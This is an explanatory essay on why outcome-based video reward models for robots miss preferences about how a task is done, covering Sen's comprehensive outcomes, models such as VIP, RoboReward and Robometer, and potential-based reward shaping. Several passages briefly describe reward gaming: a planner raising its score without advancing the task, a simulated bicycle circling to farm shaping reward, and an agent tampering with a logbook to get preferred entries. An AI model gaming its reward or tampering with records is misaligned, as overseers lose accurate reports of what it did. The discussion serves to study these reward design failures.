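# Preferences about results and preferences about how a task is done: what outcome-based video rewards miss

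## What is the difference between wanting a result and wanting it reached a certain way?

In robot learning, a robot acquires a skill from data or practice instead of from a program that spells out every movement. Many methods use a reward, a number that scores what the robot does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise that score. It is difficult to write a good reward by hand for household work, so researchers often build one from pictures, such as a photograph of the finished task or videos of people doing it.

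Outcome-based video rewards mostly measure what the robot achieved. People who share a room with a robot also care how it did it: whether it put anyone at risk, whether it was rude, how long it took, and what it used up. Economists and moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether caring how something comes about is a separate kind of preference or just caring about the result, described more fully. The disagreement matters in robotics because a photograph describes very little of a result.

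### Four runs that end in the same photograph

Suppose a robot carries a full cup of water to a kitchen table four times while somebody is sitting in the kitchen. A step is one cycle in which the robot senses its surroundings and issues a command.

- Run A is careful. The robot goes round the person, touches nothing on the way and takes 100 steps.
- Run B is fast, at 60 steps, but the robot presses against a cabinet with 300 newtons, roughly the weight of a 30-kilogram load.
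- Run C takes the cup across the seated person's face.
- Run D uses twice the energy of run A.

A camera photographs the table when each of the four runs stops. All four photographs are the same, with the cup there and full and everything else in view where it was before.

A state is the condition of the world at one moment (where the cup is, how full it is, how the robot's arm is bent), and an action is what the robot does in one step, such as sending a command to its motors. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. The final state is the condition of the world when the task stops, and the final image is what a camera shows of it. The final state leaves out the earlier states and the actions, and the final image also leaves out whatever the camera doesn't show.

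The robot may receive a reward at every step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Sometimes later rewards are discounted, meaning each is multiplied by a fixed factor for every step before it arrives. If the only reward is one point when the cup reaches the table, all four runs have a return of 1 without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, run A has a return of about 0.37 and run B about 0.55, so run B scores higher even though it strained against the cabinet. Discounting adds a preference about speed but none about force. There are fairly exact formal answers about which other preferences a reward can express.

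An outcome preference depends only on the final state, so someone who has only outcome preferences is indifferent between any two trajectories that end in the same state. A process preference is a preference between trajectories that can hold even when their final states are the same. For example, someone has a process preference if they prefer run A to run C even though both leave the same cup in the same place.

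These preferences can conflict. Run B is faster than run A but uses more force, so a person who is in a hurry and cares about the cabinet has to weigh speed against force. The preferences can also outweigh a better result, so someone might happily accept the cup ten centimetres off its mark if that kept it away from their face on the way.

### Culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes

The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known version of this distinction in "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997). He distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it, including who did the choosing. In his example, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host insisted on that chair, but doesn't want to be the person who grabs it, and so sits somewhere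 worse if left to choose. The guest would end up in the same chair by rushing to it as by being led there by the host, but prefers to be led.

An observer who records only who sat where will find this guest erratic, because the guest seems to want the good chair one day and avoids it the next. Sen argued that the guest may be perfectly consistent, and may even be maximising something, once the ranking covers comprehensive outcomes. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, quotes a later, higher-stakes example of Sen's, in which a presidential candidate wants to win the election but also to "win it fairly". We can't tell from the vote totals alone whether the candidate won fairly.

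Qizilbash also adapts a case from Sen in which the fairer process leads to the less equal result. Women have a biological advantage in life expectancy. In one scenario nobody discriminates, and a woman can expect to live to 77 and a man to 71. In the other, discrimination against the woman brings both figures to 74. The total is 148 years either way, so someone who cares about equality and looks only at how long people can live will favour the second scenario. As Qizilbash reads Sen, it is reasonable for the objection to discrimination to outweigh that preference.

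Martin Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* (2007) builds on Sen's paper and examines how the standard theory of choice changes when people also care about processes. Economists usually assume that people care only about final outcomes, not the procedures that produce them. One test of consistent choice in the standard theory is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, under which someone who picks x when y is available should not pick y on another occasion when x is available. Sandbu shows that people who care about processes can still satisfy this axiom if certain separability conditions hold. Separability generally means that how a person ranks one component does not depend on the level of another.

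Sandbu also considers why a process has value at all. The usual answers are that it is useful for something else or good in itself, but Sandbu argues that many cases fit neither. A process may need to be useful to have any value, yet get that value from something other than its usefulness. In Run A, for example, going round the seated person has value only because there is a cup to deliver. A robot that took the same path with nothing to carry would not be showing anyone courtesy. But the detour does not deliver the cup any better, and its value comes from the consideration it shows. Sandbu explains such value by symbolic and evidential relations between processes and outcomes.

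How a robot does a task is also evidence about its future results, so even a person who cares only about results has some reason to care about the process. A robot that carries full cups across people's faces will probably tip one sooner or later. Someone choosing which robot to keep therefore has a reason to prefer the one that produced run A, because its later runs are likely to turn out better. The photograph of the present run doesn't help that person choose either.

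### Could the history simply go into the outcome?

One could object, based on Sen's own wording, that if a comprehensive outcome is an outcome, then a process preference is just an outcome preference with a longer description. Run A ends with "the cup on the table after a detour" and run C with "the cup on the table after passing across someone's face". The objector would say that these are two different outcomes, so preferring one to the other needs no special category.

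Moral philosophers routinely treat an act as part of its own outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes the project of restating rival moral theories as rankings of outcomes, and reports that it is now standard for an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. Suppose breaking a promise would cause exactly as much pleasure as keeping it. On a narrow view that counts only pleasure, the two acts rank equally. On the broad view, the outcome of breaking the promise includes the breach itself, which can make that outcome rank lower.

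Nothing in the mathematics of preference forbids this, and the trouble is rather that it permits too much. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) compares preferences over world-states, which are snapshots of the universe at an instant, with preferences over world-trajectories, which are whole histories. If histories are what an agent ranks, then no series of choices can ever count as incoherent. Ngo credits the reason to the AI researcher Rohin Shah: there is always some utility function that gives top marks to exactly those histories in which the agent made the choices it did make. (Ngo later added a note doubting that the two definitions were useful, while standing by the broad thrust.)

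Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism and corrigibility* gives the example of a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and keeps going. This wastes money if the customer cares which pizza ends up on the plate. But a customer who has no interest in pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen is buying cheap entertainment. If the running counts as part of the outcome, the repeated swaps are not evidence of a mistake.

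Philosophers have the same worry about ethics. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, discusses the fear that redescribing outcomes might leave both consequentialism and expected utility theory without normative content. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, accepts that consequentialism would be empty if every moral theory could be recast as a version of it, but argues that several sorts of theory cannot be once "maximising the good" is defined precisely.

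Roboticists can leave that dispute open, but they need to recognize that whether a preference concerns outcomes depends on how outcomes are described. Given a rule that turns a trajectory into a description, a preference concerns outcomes relative to that rule if the person is always indifferent between two trajectories with the same description. If the rule keeps the whole history, every preference trivially concerns outcomes. If it keeps only a list of where the objects are at the end, the preference for run A over run C does not qualify, because the two lists match. If it keeps only the photograph, even fewer preferences qualify. Qizilbash similarly concludes that whether Sen's work counts as consequentialist depends on whether "outcome" means the comprehensive or the culmination kind.

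The objection is correct about language, since anyone can widen the description of an outcome by adding a clause, but it does very little to help a robot. The robot's reward comes from a picture, and calling run C "a different outcome" does not change that picture. Recording more of what happened requires another instrument, such as a force sensor in the robot's wrist, or a video of the whole run.

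One version of the objection holds that the final state already contains the history. If the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, the exact present state of the universe fixes its past, so a perfect snapshot of the kitchen and everything it has interacted with would contain the path of the cup. Ngo sets this aside by restricting the claim to large-scale phenomena, and Byrnes calls it a technicality. On this view, a preference for telling the truth now would become a preference about how atoms are arranged later, so complicated that nobody could write it down and no kitchen camera could check it.

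The other, better version appeals to records. A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagines a world with a logbook in which every event appears as it happens. Preferences about history could then be expressed as preferences about what the book contains at the end. Byrnes answers with two extremes. If the agent can tamper with the book, it will, because tampering is the easiest way to get the entries it prefers. If the book is perfect and tamper-proof, the agent in effect has preferences about history, and the book is a detail of how the designers implemented them. The same applies to a robot that logs its peak contact force. A final state that includes the log can separate run B from run A, but only because the log is accurate and somebody decided before the run to keep one.

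Some goals also can't be verified from any single ordinary snapshot. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. In any given year, the records of earlier readers may be gone. Another example, which Ngo got from Shah, is a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing that the rest had come before it. Ngo puts limits on time and resources in the same class, which also covers run D's energy use. Such goals can often be recognized by their wording. In Byrnes's example, "humans will remain in control" differs from "humans will eventually wind up in control" because a plan that disempowers people and later restores their control satisfies only the second. In the kitchen, "the cup stays away from the person" differs in the same way from "the cup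 ends up away from the person", and all four runs meet the second, weaker condition.

### What a run leaves behind

The commenter with the logbook also argued that the world is full of records, and that altering all of them consistently and in secret is impossible. A kitchen contains some records too, in the form of traces. A trace is an effect of how the robot did the task that remains in the final state, whether or not the camera shows it. How much a photograph misses depends largely on which traces a run leaves.

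Strictly speaking, no two runs end in the same state. Ngo notes that someone who travels in a circle returns slightly older and with new memories. People treat two states as the same by ignoring details they consider unimportant, such as exactly when leaves rustle. The question for a robot is therefore whether the final image shows the details that somebody cares about.

| What happened during the run | What remains when the task stops | Whether the final image shows it |
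|---|---|---|
| Water slops over the rim | A puddle on the table | Yes, until it dries |
| The robot presses the cabinet with 300 newtons (run B) | Possibly a strained hinge | No |
| The robot uses twice the energy (run D) | A lower battery charge | Only if a charge display is in view |
| The robot finishes 40 steps sooner (run B) | An earlier finishing time | Only with a clock in view and a known start |
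| The cup crosses someone's face (run C) | Nothing in the room | No |

The puddle is the easy case, because a reward can reflect this preference about process by checking only the result. None of the four runs left a puddle, since their photographs match. If the robot had spilled water, the final image would have differed from a picture of the task done properly, and a reward that compares the two closely enough could have lowered the score without any information about how the spill happened. The camera would have to take the picture before the puddle dried.

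The strain on the hinge is part of the final state, but the picture doesn't show it. A better inspection at the end would be enough, even if nobody watched the run. An inspector could open the cabinet door, read the battery level, and weigh the cup if it might not be full. But the inspector has to know where to look, and a hinge is not an obvious place to check after an errand with a cup of water. The damage may also stay hidden for weeks, until the door sags, and by then it will be hard to connect with one run among hundreds.

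A fright or a rude gesture leaves no trace in the final image or in a household robot's description of the kitchen. The seated person remembers the cup going past, and that memory is a physical fact about their brain. Ngo counts an agent's memories as part of the state in this kind of argument, but neither the robot's description nor the image includes what people remember. Someone could ask the person, but that would mean consulting a witness to the run.

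If a robot passes a cup over a sleeping person's face and nothing spills, the person wakes with no idea that it happened. Many people would still object, partly because of what might happen next time and partly, perhaps, because it is no way to treat someone. We would need experiments to learn how much weight people give to these concerns. But even a thorough inspection of the kitchen afterwards would not reveal what the robot did, so a reward can take account of it only if something recorded the run as it happened.

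## How are goal images and videos of people turned into rewards?

A camera often records the whole run, so the video may show some of what the final photograph leaves out. Whether this affects the robot's reward depends on the reward model, a learned model that scores behaviour, usually from video and a written instruction. Reward models differ in their inputs, their training labels and what raises their scores. Most current ones use far more than the final image, but their labels nearly always record how far the task got, so little in their training distinguishes a careful run from a careless one that ends the same way.

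### Distance to a goal image

A goal image is a picture of the desired final state, such as the full cup on the kitchen table. Researchers compare it with the camera's current picture using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from pictures. The network learns to give similar lists to pictures that are alike in the ways that matter. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel would work badly, since a change in the light alters nearly every pixel.

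Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, built an influential early model of this kind, called VIP. Write o for the current picture, g for the goal image and φ for the network. The current picture's score is

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where the bars stand for the distance between the two embeddings. The score is zero when the embeddings match and falls as they move apart. The reward for a step is the score after the step minus the score before it. If a step brings the embedding from a distance of 10 to a distance of 7, the robot receives a reward of 3. If the next step takes it back to 9, the reward is −2.

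The network learned from part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday things. The videos needed no progress labels. Ma and colleagues cut them into clips and treated the last frame of each clip as its goal. They gave the goal frame a reward of 0 and every other frame a reward of −1, so that, without discounting, a frame 30 steps before the goal has a total future reward of −30. A learning algorithm normally needs to know which action led from one frame to the next, but videos of people contain no robot actions. The researchers therefore solved a related problem, known as the dual, that doesn't require actions. Training then adjusts φ until S(o; g) approximates the discounted count of steps remaining. VIP's score is therefore closer to an estimate of how much longer a person would take to reach the goal than to a measure of visual similarity.

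VIP produced useful rewards for robots that did not appear in its training videos. In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, a planner that chose movements by VIP's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, and 44% with more search. With other image networks, the planner often did worse when it searched more, because it found movements that raised the score without advancing the task. In a test where a real arm learned to fold a towel from about 20 demonstrations, plain imitation succeeded in 20% of trials, and imitation that gave more weight to steps with high VIP reward succeeded in 90%. Each method had only ten trials.

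VIP gives a progress reward, a reward at each step for getting closer to completing the task. This helps when a robot rarely completes a task by chance. When Ma and colleagues rewarded the simulated robot only for finishing, it almost never finished, so it had nothing to learn from and learned none of the tasks.

When the robot in run A carries the cup round the seated person, the picture may look less like the goal for a while, which makes the reward negative. The loss is temporary because the changes in S over a run add up to the last score minus the first. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 reward models, describes the same effect when a robot backs away from an object to grip it again. A reward based on distance to the goal can fall during the retreat even though the task is advancing.

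VIP needs a photograph of the goal, but people usually find it easier to say what they want. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network that embeds sentences in the same space as images, so the score can be the similarity between the current picture and an instruction. LIV was trained on EPIC-KITCHENS, a set of about 90,000 short first-person clips of people working in kitchens, with text annotations. Its training combines VIP's objective with that of CLIP, an earlier model that matches images to captions. The CLIP part pulls the last frame of each clip towards its own annotation and away from the others, so the words are matched to a picture of the result. If an annotation read "put the cup down gently", training would match "gently" to a picture of a cup standing on a table.

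It is less clear how well LIV scores videos of unfamiliar robots. Ma and colleagues found that it often gave sensible step-by-step scores to robot videos, although the kitchen clips it was trained on contained no robots. But in *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested it on successful videos of simulated tasks that were new to it and found a correlation of −0.03 between its scores and time. After further training on demonstrations from the same simulator, the correlation rose to 0.55.

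Recordings of people are attractive because they are plentiful and nobody has to operate a robot to make them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey of learning from first-person video, describe several other ways to get a reward from them:

- DVD learns from human videos and a little robot data to judge whether two videos show the same task. A robot scores well if its video matches a person's.
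- XIRL aligns demonstrations by different bodies in time and rewards a robot for approaching the embedding of the goal.
- Rank2Reward learns to put the frames of a demonstration in order, and uses the result as a measure of progress.

These methods use the person's video mainly to identify the task and measure progress at a given moment. Wang and colleagues point out that such videos contain no robot commands and do not fully determine the forces involved.

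### A grade for the ending

Another approach is to judge a run after it ends. A success detector gives a yes or a no. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found that robots in simulation learned much faster from a model that predicted degrees of completion than from one that predicted only success or failure. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale, so the RoboReward model grades each run from 1 to 5.

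RoboReward is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and outputs text or scores. It receives the full video and the task instruction. A grade of 1 means that the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, and 5 means that the final state satisfies every requirement. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces the grading instruction that accompanies each video, which is to "judge only the final state without time limits". Under this rubric, all four runs with the cup earn a 5, including the one that moves the cup across the seated person's face, even though the model receives the frames that show this movement.

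Its training labels follow the same principle. Most of its videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Lee and colleagues gave every demonstration they took from it a 5 because they counted demonstrations as successes. A video in which the arm scraped a cabinet would therefore have the same label as one in which the arm avoided it.

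A model trained only on 5s could score every video 5, so the researchers needed failures. They made failures from the successful videos in two ways. One was to keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. The other was to cut the video short, before the robot finished. Another VLM then checked that each new grade fitted the rubric. The researchers also added RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures in which people had scored how well each run accomplished its instruction.

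Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller of two RoboReward models rose from 0.845 to 1.450 grades. The error hardly changed on the RoboArena videos alone, which suggests that the artificial failures mainly helped with the many robots and scenes that RoboArena lacks. But in every artificial failure, the robot achieved too little or did the wrong task, so none shows a robot reaching the right result in a bad way.

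The grades are good enough to train a real robot. Lee and colleagues used the larger model's grades to train an arm on two tasks. Its success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person supplied the rewards instead, the arm reached 75% and 90%.

### The position of a frame in a demonstration

A grade at the end does not show which part of the run helped, so many researchers want a score for every frame. The easiest label to produce is the frame's position in the video. If a successful demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. In a video of 50 frames, frame 25 gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1.

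ReWiND trains its reward model on this label. The model takes the instruction and the video frames so far as input, and training penalises the squared difference between its score and t/T. When the video and the instruction do not match, the target is zero throughout. For a new task, the model needs only a sentence describing it and the robot's own video.

Zhang and colleagues also needed failures, and they made them by playing part of each successful video backwards. For example, if a robot reaches for a cup and grasps it at frame 30 of 50, they keep the first 30 frames, then add the preceding ten in reverse order, so that the gripper appears to let go and retreat. The label rises to 0.6 and falls back to 0.4, which teaches the model that a score can go down. On simulated tasks it had not trained on, the rank correlation between its scores and the true order of failed, nearly successful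 and successful runs was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without.

VIP rewards the robot for the change in its score, whereas ReWiND gives the score itself as a reward at every step and adds a bonus for success. This creates a possibly unintended preference about time. If progress rose evenly, a 100-step run would collect about 50 points from the progress scores, and a 60-step run only about 30. The bonus is the same for both, so only discounting can make the faster run worth more. Whatever effect this has in practice, robots did learn new tasks with ReWiND. In an hour of practice on five real-world tasks, a two-armed robot's average success rose from 12% to 68%.

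In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) obtained progress scores without any additional training. Their method, GVL, gives a general-purpose VLM an instruction and 30 frames from a video, and asks for a completion percentage for each frame. The researchers shuffled all the frames except the first, because the VLM tended to return steadily rising percentages for every video, good or bad, when it received the frames in order. They kept the first frame in place because many videos look just as plausible in reverse, so the right order would be ambiguous without a fixed starting frame.

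GVL does not fit a network to labels, but it still uses t/T. The researchers define the correct score of an expert's frame as t/T. They can also show the VLM an example video with every frame labeled this way, and this can be a video of a person doing the task. They measure quality with Value-Order Correlation, which compares the ranking of the frames by score with their order in time. A value of 1 means the two orders match. On 250 difficult two-armed tasks, the median was only 0.12 without an example, and a single example of the same task raised it to 0.37.

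The shuffling makes GVL sensitive to some features of how a run went. A robot that grasps, misses and tries again produces many similar frames, which are hard for the VLM to order, so the correlation drops. This helps filter out fumbled runs. But DROID, a large household dataset, had an average correlation of −0.01, and Ma and colleagues found that many of its low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or an arm blocking the view. GVL could also give a high score to a smooth but objectionable run, since the frames of a cup passing steadily across someone's face would be easy to order.

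### What a label based on time teaches

Using t/T as a label assumes that later frames are better. This is reasonable for a successful demonstration as a whole, which ends in a better state than it began, but much less reasonable for individual frames. If the person operating a robot stops to think between frames 20 and 30 of a 50-frame demonstration, the label still rises from 0.4 to 0.6, though nothing happens. Similarly, if the robot's elbow scrapes a cabinet at frame 25, the label rises just as it would have without the scrape.

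Dividing by T also removes the run's duration, so the labels don't show whether a run was quick or slow, even though they are computed only from time. The frame halfway through a run is labeled 0.5 and the last frame is labeled 1, whether the run takes 60 steps or 100.

The problem grows when nearly all the training videos are successes, which Liang and colleagues report in their survey is typical of the large robot collections. A model can then fit the labels fairly well by estimating how much of the video has gone by. Training includes no cases where time passes and the task goes backwards, so it doesn't penalize this shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found this when they gave ReWiND's network the position of every frame instead of only the first. Its scores then followed time more closely in successful videos of new tasks, a test that resembles its training labels, with the correlation rising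 from 0.79 to 0.85. But it got worse at ranking failures below successes, where the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and so was less useful for training a robot.

In their survey, Liang and colleagues show with an experiment how weak the usual test is. They assembled 1,117 videos of real robots and labelled when each part of a task was achieved and when it was undone. They then compared 27 reward models and general-purpose VLMs with a control that ignored the video and output only the elapsed time. On successful runs, the control's order correlation was a perfect 1.000, higher than any model's, but it scored zero at both ranking runs by completeness and detecting setbacks. On runs that lost ground or ended incomplete, nearly two thirds of the models usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

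A high correlation with time order can also mislead for models that don't learn from t/T, such as RoboReward. Its smaller version had a correlation of 0.807 but registered only about 4% of the setbacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most small changes and its makers designed it to judge how a run ends. It was among the better models at identifying completed runs.

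Rewinding gives a model some examples of falling labels, but they are imperfect. As the survey notes, a real setback such as a dropped object still happens forwards in time, and a reversed video may not look like one. Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound clips are physically impossible, but argue that this does no harm because a robot will never produce them. Better examples of setbacks would make progress scores more accurate, but would not affect run C, in which the cup keeps moving closer to the table as it passes the person's face.

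### Comparisons between runs

Labels based on position are hard to apply to failures. If a robot picks up a marker, drops it and gropes for it, nobody can say with confidence that frame 30 is 43% of the way to completion. It is easier to say that the run was worse than a successful one. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of comparison to a progress model.

Robometer takes an instruction and one or two videos. It gives each frame a progress score and an estimate of whether the task is complete. If there are two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. It was trained on more than a million recordings, which include 21 kinds of robot, human videos such as those in EPIC-KITCHENS, and many failures. Its training objective combines the errors in predicting three things: t/T for successful demonstrations, completion (only the last frame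 of a demonstration counts as complete), and which video is preferred.

The preferences came from rules rather than from people watching pairs of videos. Each pair is of one of these kinds:

- **Different levels of completion.** Both videos have the same instruction. A successful demonstration beats a failure, and otherwise the run with more progress wins.
- **Different tasks.** The video that matches the instruction beats a video of something else.
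- **Forwards and rewound.** A clip that runs forwards beats one in which part of the action goes backwards.

Liang and colleagues say the first kind teaches the model to distinguish "execution quality". The phrase more naturally means how well a robot carried out a run, regardless of whether it succeeded. Their rule pairs only videos that differ in outcome or progress, so it never pairs two complete successes. It could not produce a comparison between runs A and C, which differ only in whether the robot respected the person in the chair.

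Adding comparisons fixed much of what was wrong with progress labels alone. With only progress labels, Robometer's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with time in successful videos from unfamiliar scenes, but the average final score was only 0.08 higher for successes than for failures. Adding comparisons widened this gap to 0.24, and including failed runs widened it to 0.32, while the correlation with time barely changed. On a real robot, training with Robometer's rewards raised success at a one-stage task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward, which often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

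The design also deliberately discards some information about process. When comparing videos, Robometer reduces each one to eight frames, because a model might otherwise treat a video's length as a sign of quality. This is sensible for judging completion across many robots and cameras, but it means that a quick run and a slow one can look the same. In a half-minute run, the frames are about four seconds apart, which is long enough for a cup to pass someone's face between frames.

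### Five kinds of score

The survey by Liang and colleagues sorts its 114 methods into five families according to what a model's direct output represents. Robo-Dopamine, in one family, compares pictures from before and after a movement and returns a signed number, positive if the movement helped. RynnValue, in another, estimates how many seconds remain until the task is complete.

| Family | Question | Examples |
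|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | RoboReward |
| Absolute Progress | How far along is it? | VIP, LIV, GVL, ReWiND |
| Relative | Which is better? | Robo-Dopamine |
| Temporal Value | Which stage has it reached, and how well is it going? | RynnValue |
| Hybrid | Several of these together | Robometer |

Whether a model can reflect a process preference depends on its labels as well as its family. RynnValue's seconds include speed, because a slow run has more time left than a fast one at the same stage of the task. A Relative model can reflect whatever criterion the person or program used to label one run "better", which was completion for Robometer's comparisons. The survey also lists a few methods whose labels are more closely tied to how the robot acts. Flora-Rewarder scores the quality of individual actions as well as the whole run, and VeriFine-Judge assesses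 whether a proposed action is safe. In Freeform Preference Learning, people compare runs on a criterion that they name in words, so they could watch two robots deliver the same full cup and prefer the one that kept it away from somebody's face.

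## Which rewards can express a process preference, and why can a progress reward not?

A progress reward gives the robot the change in its progress score at every step. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the total doesn't depend on what happened in between. An ordinary reward on states and actions can express many preferences about the middle of the run, as long as it penalizes bad behavior and never cancels the penalty later. Other preferences also require a memory of what happened earlier in the run.

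### Why the middle cancels

Write Φ(s) for the progress score of state s, and suppose that each step pays the score after it minus the score before it. Over three steps, the robot earns

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the undiscounted return is Φ(end) − Φ(start) for any number of steps.

Suppose the four runs with the cup start at a score of 0.20, because the robot is already holding the cup, and end at 0.95. Each run earns a total reward of 0.75. Setbacks don't change this total. If the score goes from 0.20 to 0.60, falls to 0.40 and then rises to 0.95, the rewards are 0.40, −0.20 and 0.55, which add up to 0.75.

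Putting the process into the score does not fix this. Suppose an engineer lowers Φ by 0.5 whenever the cup is within 30 centimetres of a face. In run C, the robot loses 0.5 when the cup enters this zone and gets 0.5 back when the cup leaves, so the total is still 0.75. The penalty would last only if the run ended with the cup still in the zone.

The formula shows only that the return depends on the last score. VIP computes its score from a single picture, so its last score can't reflect anything that is no longer visible in the last picture. ReWiND's model receives all the frames so far and could in principle give run C a lower last score than run A, but nothing in its training labels would lead it to do so.

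The cancellation also affects only the return, so an engineer who plots the scores over time can still see the dip in the middle. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) suggests using progress models as general evaluators of what a robot is doing, as well as for rewards.

Discounting changes the result slightly. Let γ be the discount factor, and let each step pay γΦ(next) − Φ(now). The intermediate scores still cancel, and over T steps the return is

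γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

With γ = 0.99, the rough 60-step run B earns about 0.55 × 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.32, and the careful 100-step run A earns about 0.37 × 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.15. The formula depends on the middle of the run only through the number of steps, so discounting again adds only a preference for speed. That preference can easily favour bad conduct. If run C, which moves straight across the person's face, takes 80 steps, it earns about 0.23 and also beats run A.

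*TimeRewarder* (2025) describes a reward of this form, learned from expert videos without action labels. Its score measures the distance still to go instead of the distance covered, so the signs are reversed.

### The shaping theorem

Researchers originally chose this form because its terms cancel. They wanted to give robots hints that would speed up learning without changing what the robots learned to do, but their early hints often did change it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, describes a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. The bicycle can then earn more by repeating these two steps forever than by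 reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm found that their simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for each step away from the goal. A step forward and a step back then lower the score by 2 points in total, as they did before the designer added any hints.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general version of this. A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Take any reward R and any function Φ of the state, and add

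F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward for each step. The theorem states that the optimal policies are exactly the same as before. Adding F in this way is called potential-based reward shaping, and Φ is the potential.

Klassen's proof shows that adding F lowers the expected return from each state s by exactly Φ(s). This amount is the same for every action the robot can take in s, so the best action doesn't change. The argument works for any policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

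*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the converse also holds. If an added reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and must preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment or the original reward, it has to be potential-based, apart from a rescaling of the reward. Because potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, anyone who wants an added reward to change which behaviour is best should avoid it.

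The theorem needs an extra condition when runs end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping changes the return of an N-step run by γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start). The robot's actions can't change the start state, but they can change the end state. In the paper's example, a robot can finish in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, entering the first gives 990 after shaping and entering the second gives about 110, so the state with no reward looks better. The same happens for any γ above about 0.10.

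The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including when time runs out. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step removes the potential the previous step added, but no later step removes the potential the last step added, so it would otherwise stay in the total.

Under this condition, shaping adds −0.20 to each of the four runs with the cup, whatever their length. If the robot also earns 1 point for delivering the cup, discounted at 0.99 per step, shaping lowers run A's total from 0.37 to 0.17 and run B's from 0.55 to 0.35. The gap between them is still 0.18 and comes entirely from the delivery reward. Without the delivery reward, every run would earn −0.20, including one in which the robot stood still until time ran out, so a progress reward that meets the condition can't be the whole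 reward.

Some recent robot methods use this approach. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the discounted change in predicted progress to a reward for completing the task, and sets the potential to zero in terminal states. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also combines a success reward with a progress potential. In both methods, better progress predictions can help the robot learn faster, but they can't make it prefer run A to run C. That preference would have to come from the reward for completing the task.

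The theorem is about which policies are best, not which one a robot will find in limited training. If runs A and C earn the same reward, the robot may learn either, depending on what it happens to try first. A robot trained this way might well be polite even though the reward doesn't favor politeness.

### Small changes to the formula

Progress rewards don't always have the form in the theorem, and seemingly minor changes can alter what the total depends on. The table gives the totals for runs A and B when the score rises evenly from 0.20 to 0.95.

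| Reward for each step | Run A (100 steps) | Run B (60 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(next) − Φ(now), no discounting | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| γΦ(next) − Φ(now), discounted | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| The same, with the potential at the end set to zero | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Φ(next) − Φ(now), discounted | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Φ(next), no discounting | 58 | 35 |

The fourth row leaves out the γ in front of Φ(next) but still discounts each reward. *Grana* (2026), a method for long manipulation tasks, uses this form to reward short blocks of actions. The intermediate scores no longer cancel completely, because each appears with two slightly different weights. This makes early progress worth more than late progress. In a 100-step run, a gain of 0.75 is worth 0.75 if it all comes at the first step and about 0.28 if it all comes at the last.

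This is technically a process preference, since it distinguishes between two runs of the same length that end in the same state, but it is hardly the one people in the kitchen want. A robot that waits for the seated person to lean back before moving forward would earn less than one that moves forward at once and waits at the table.

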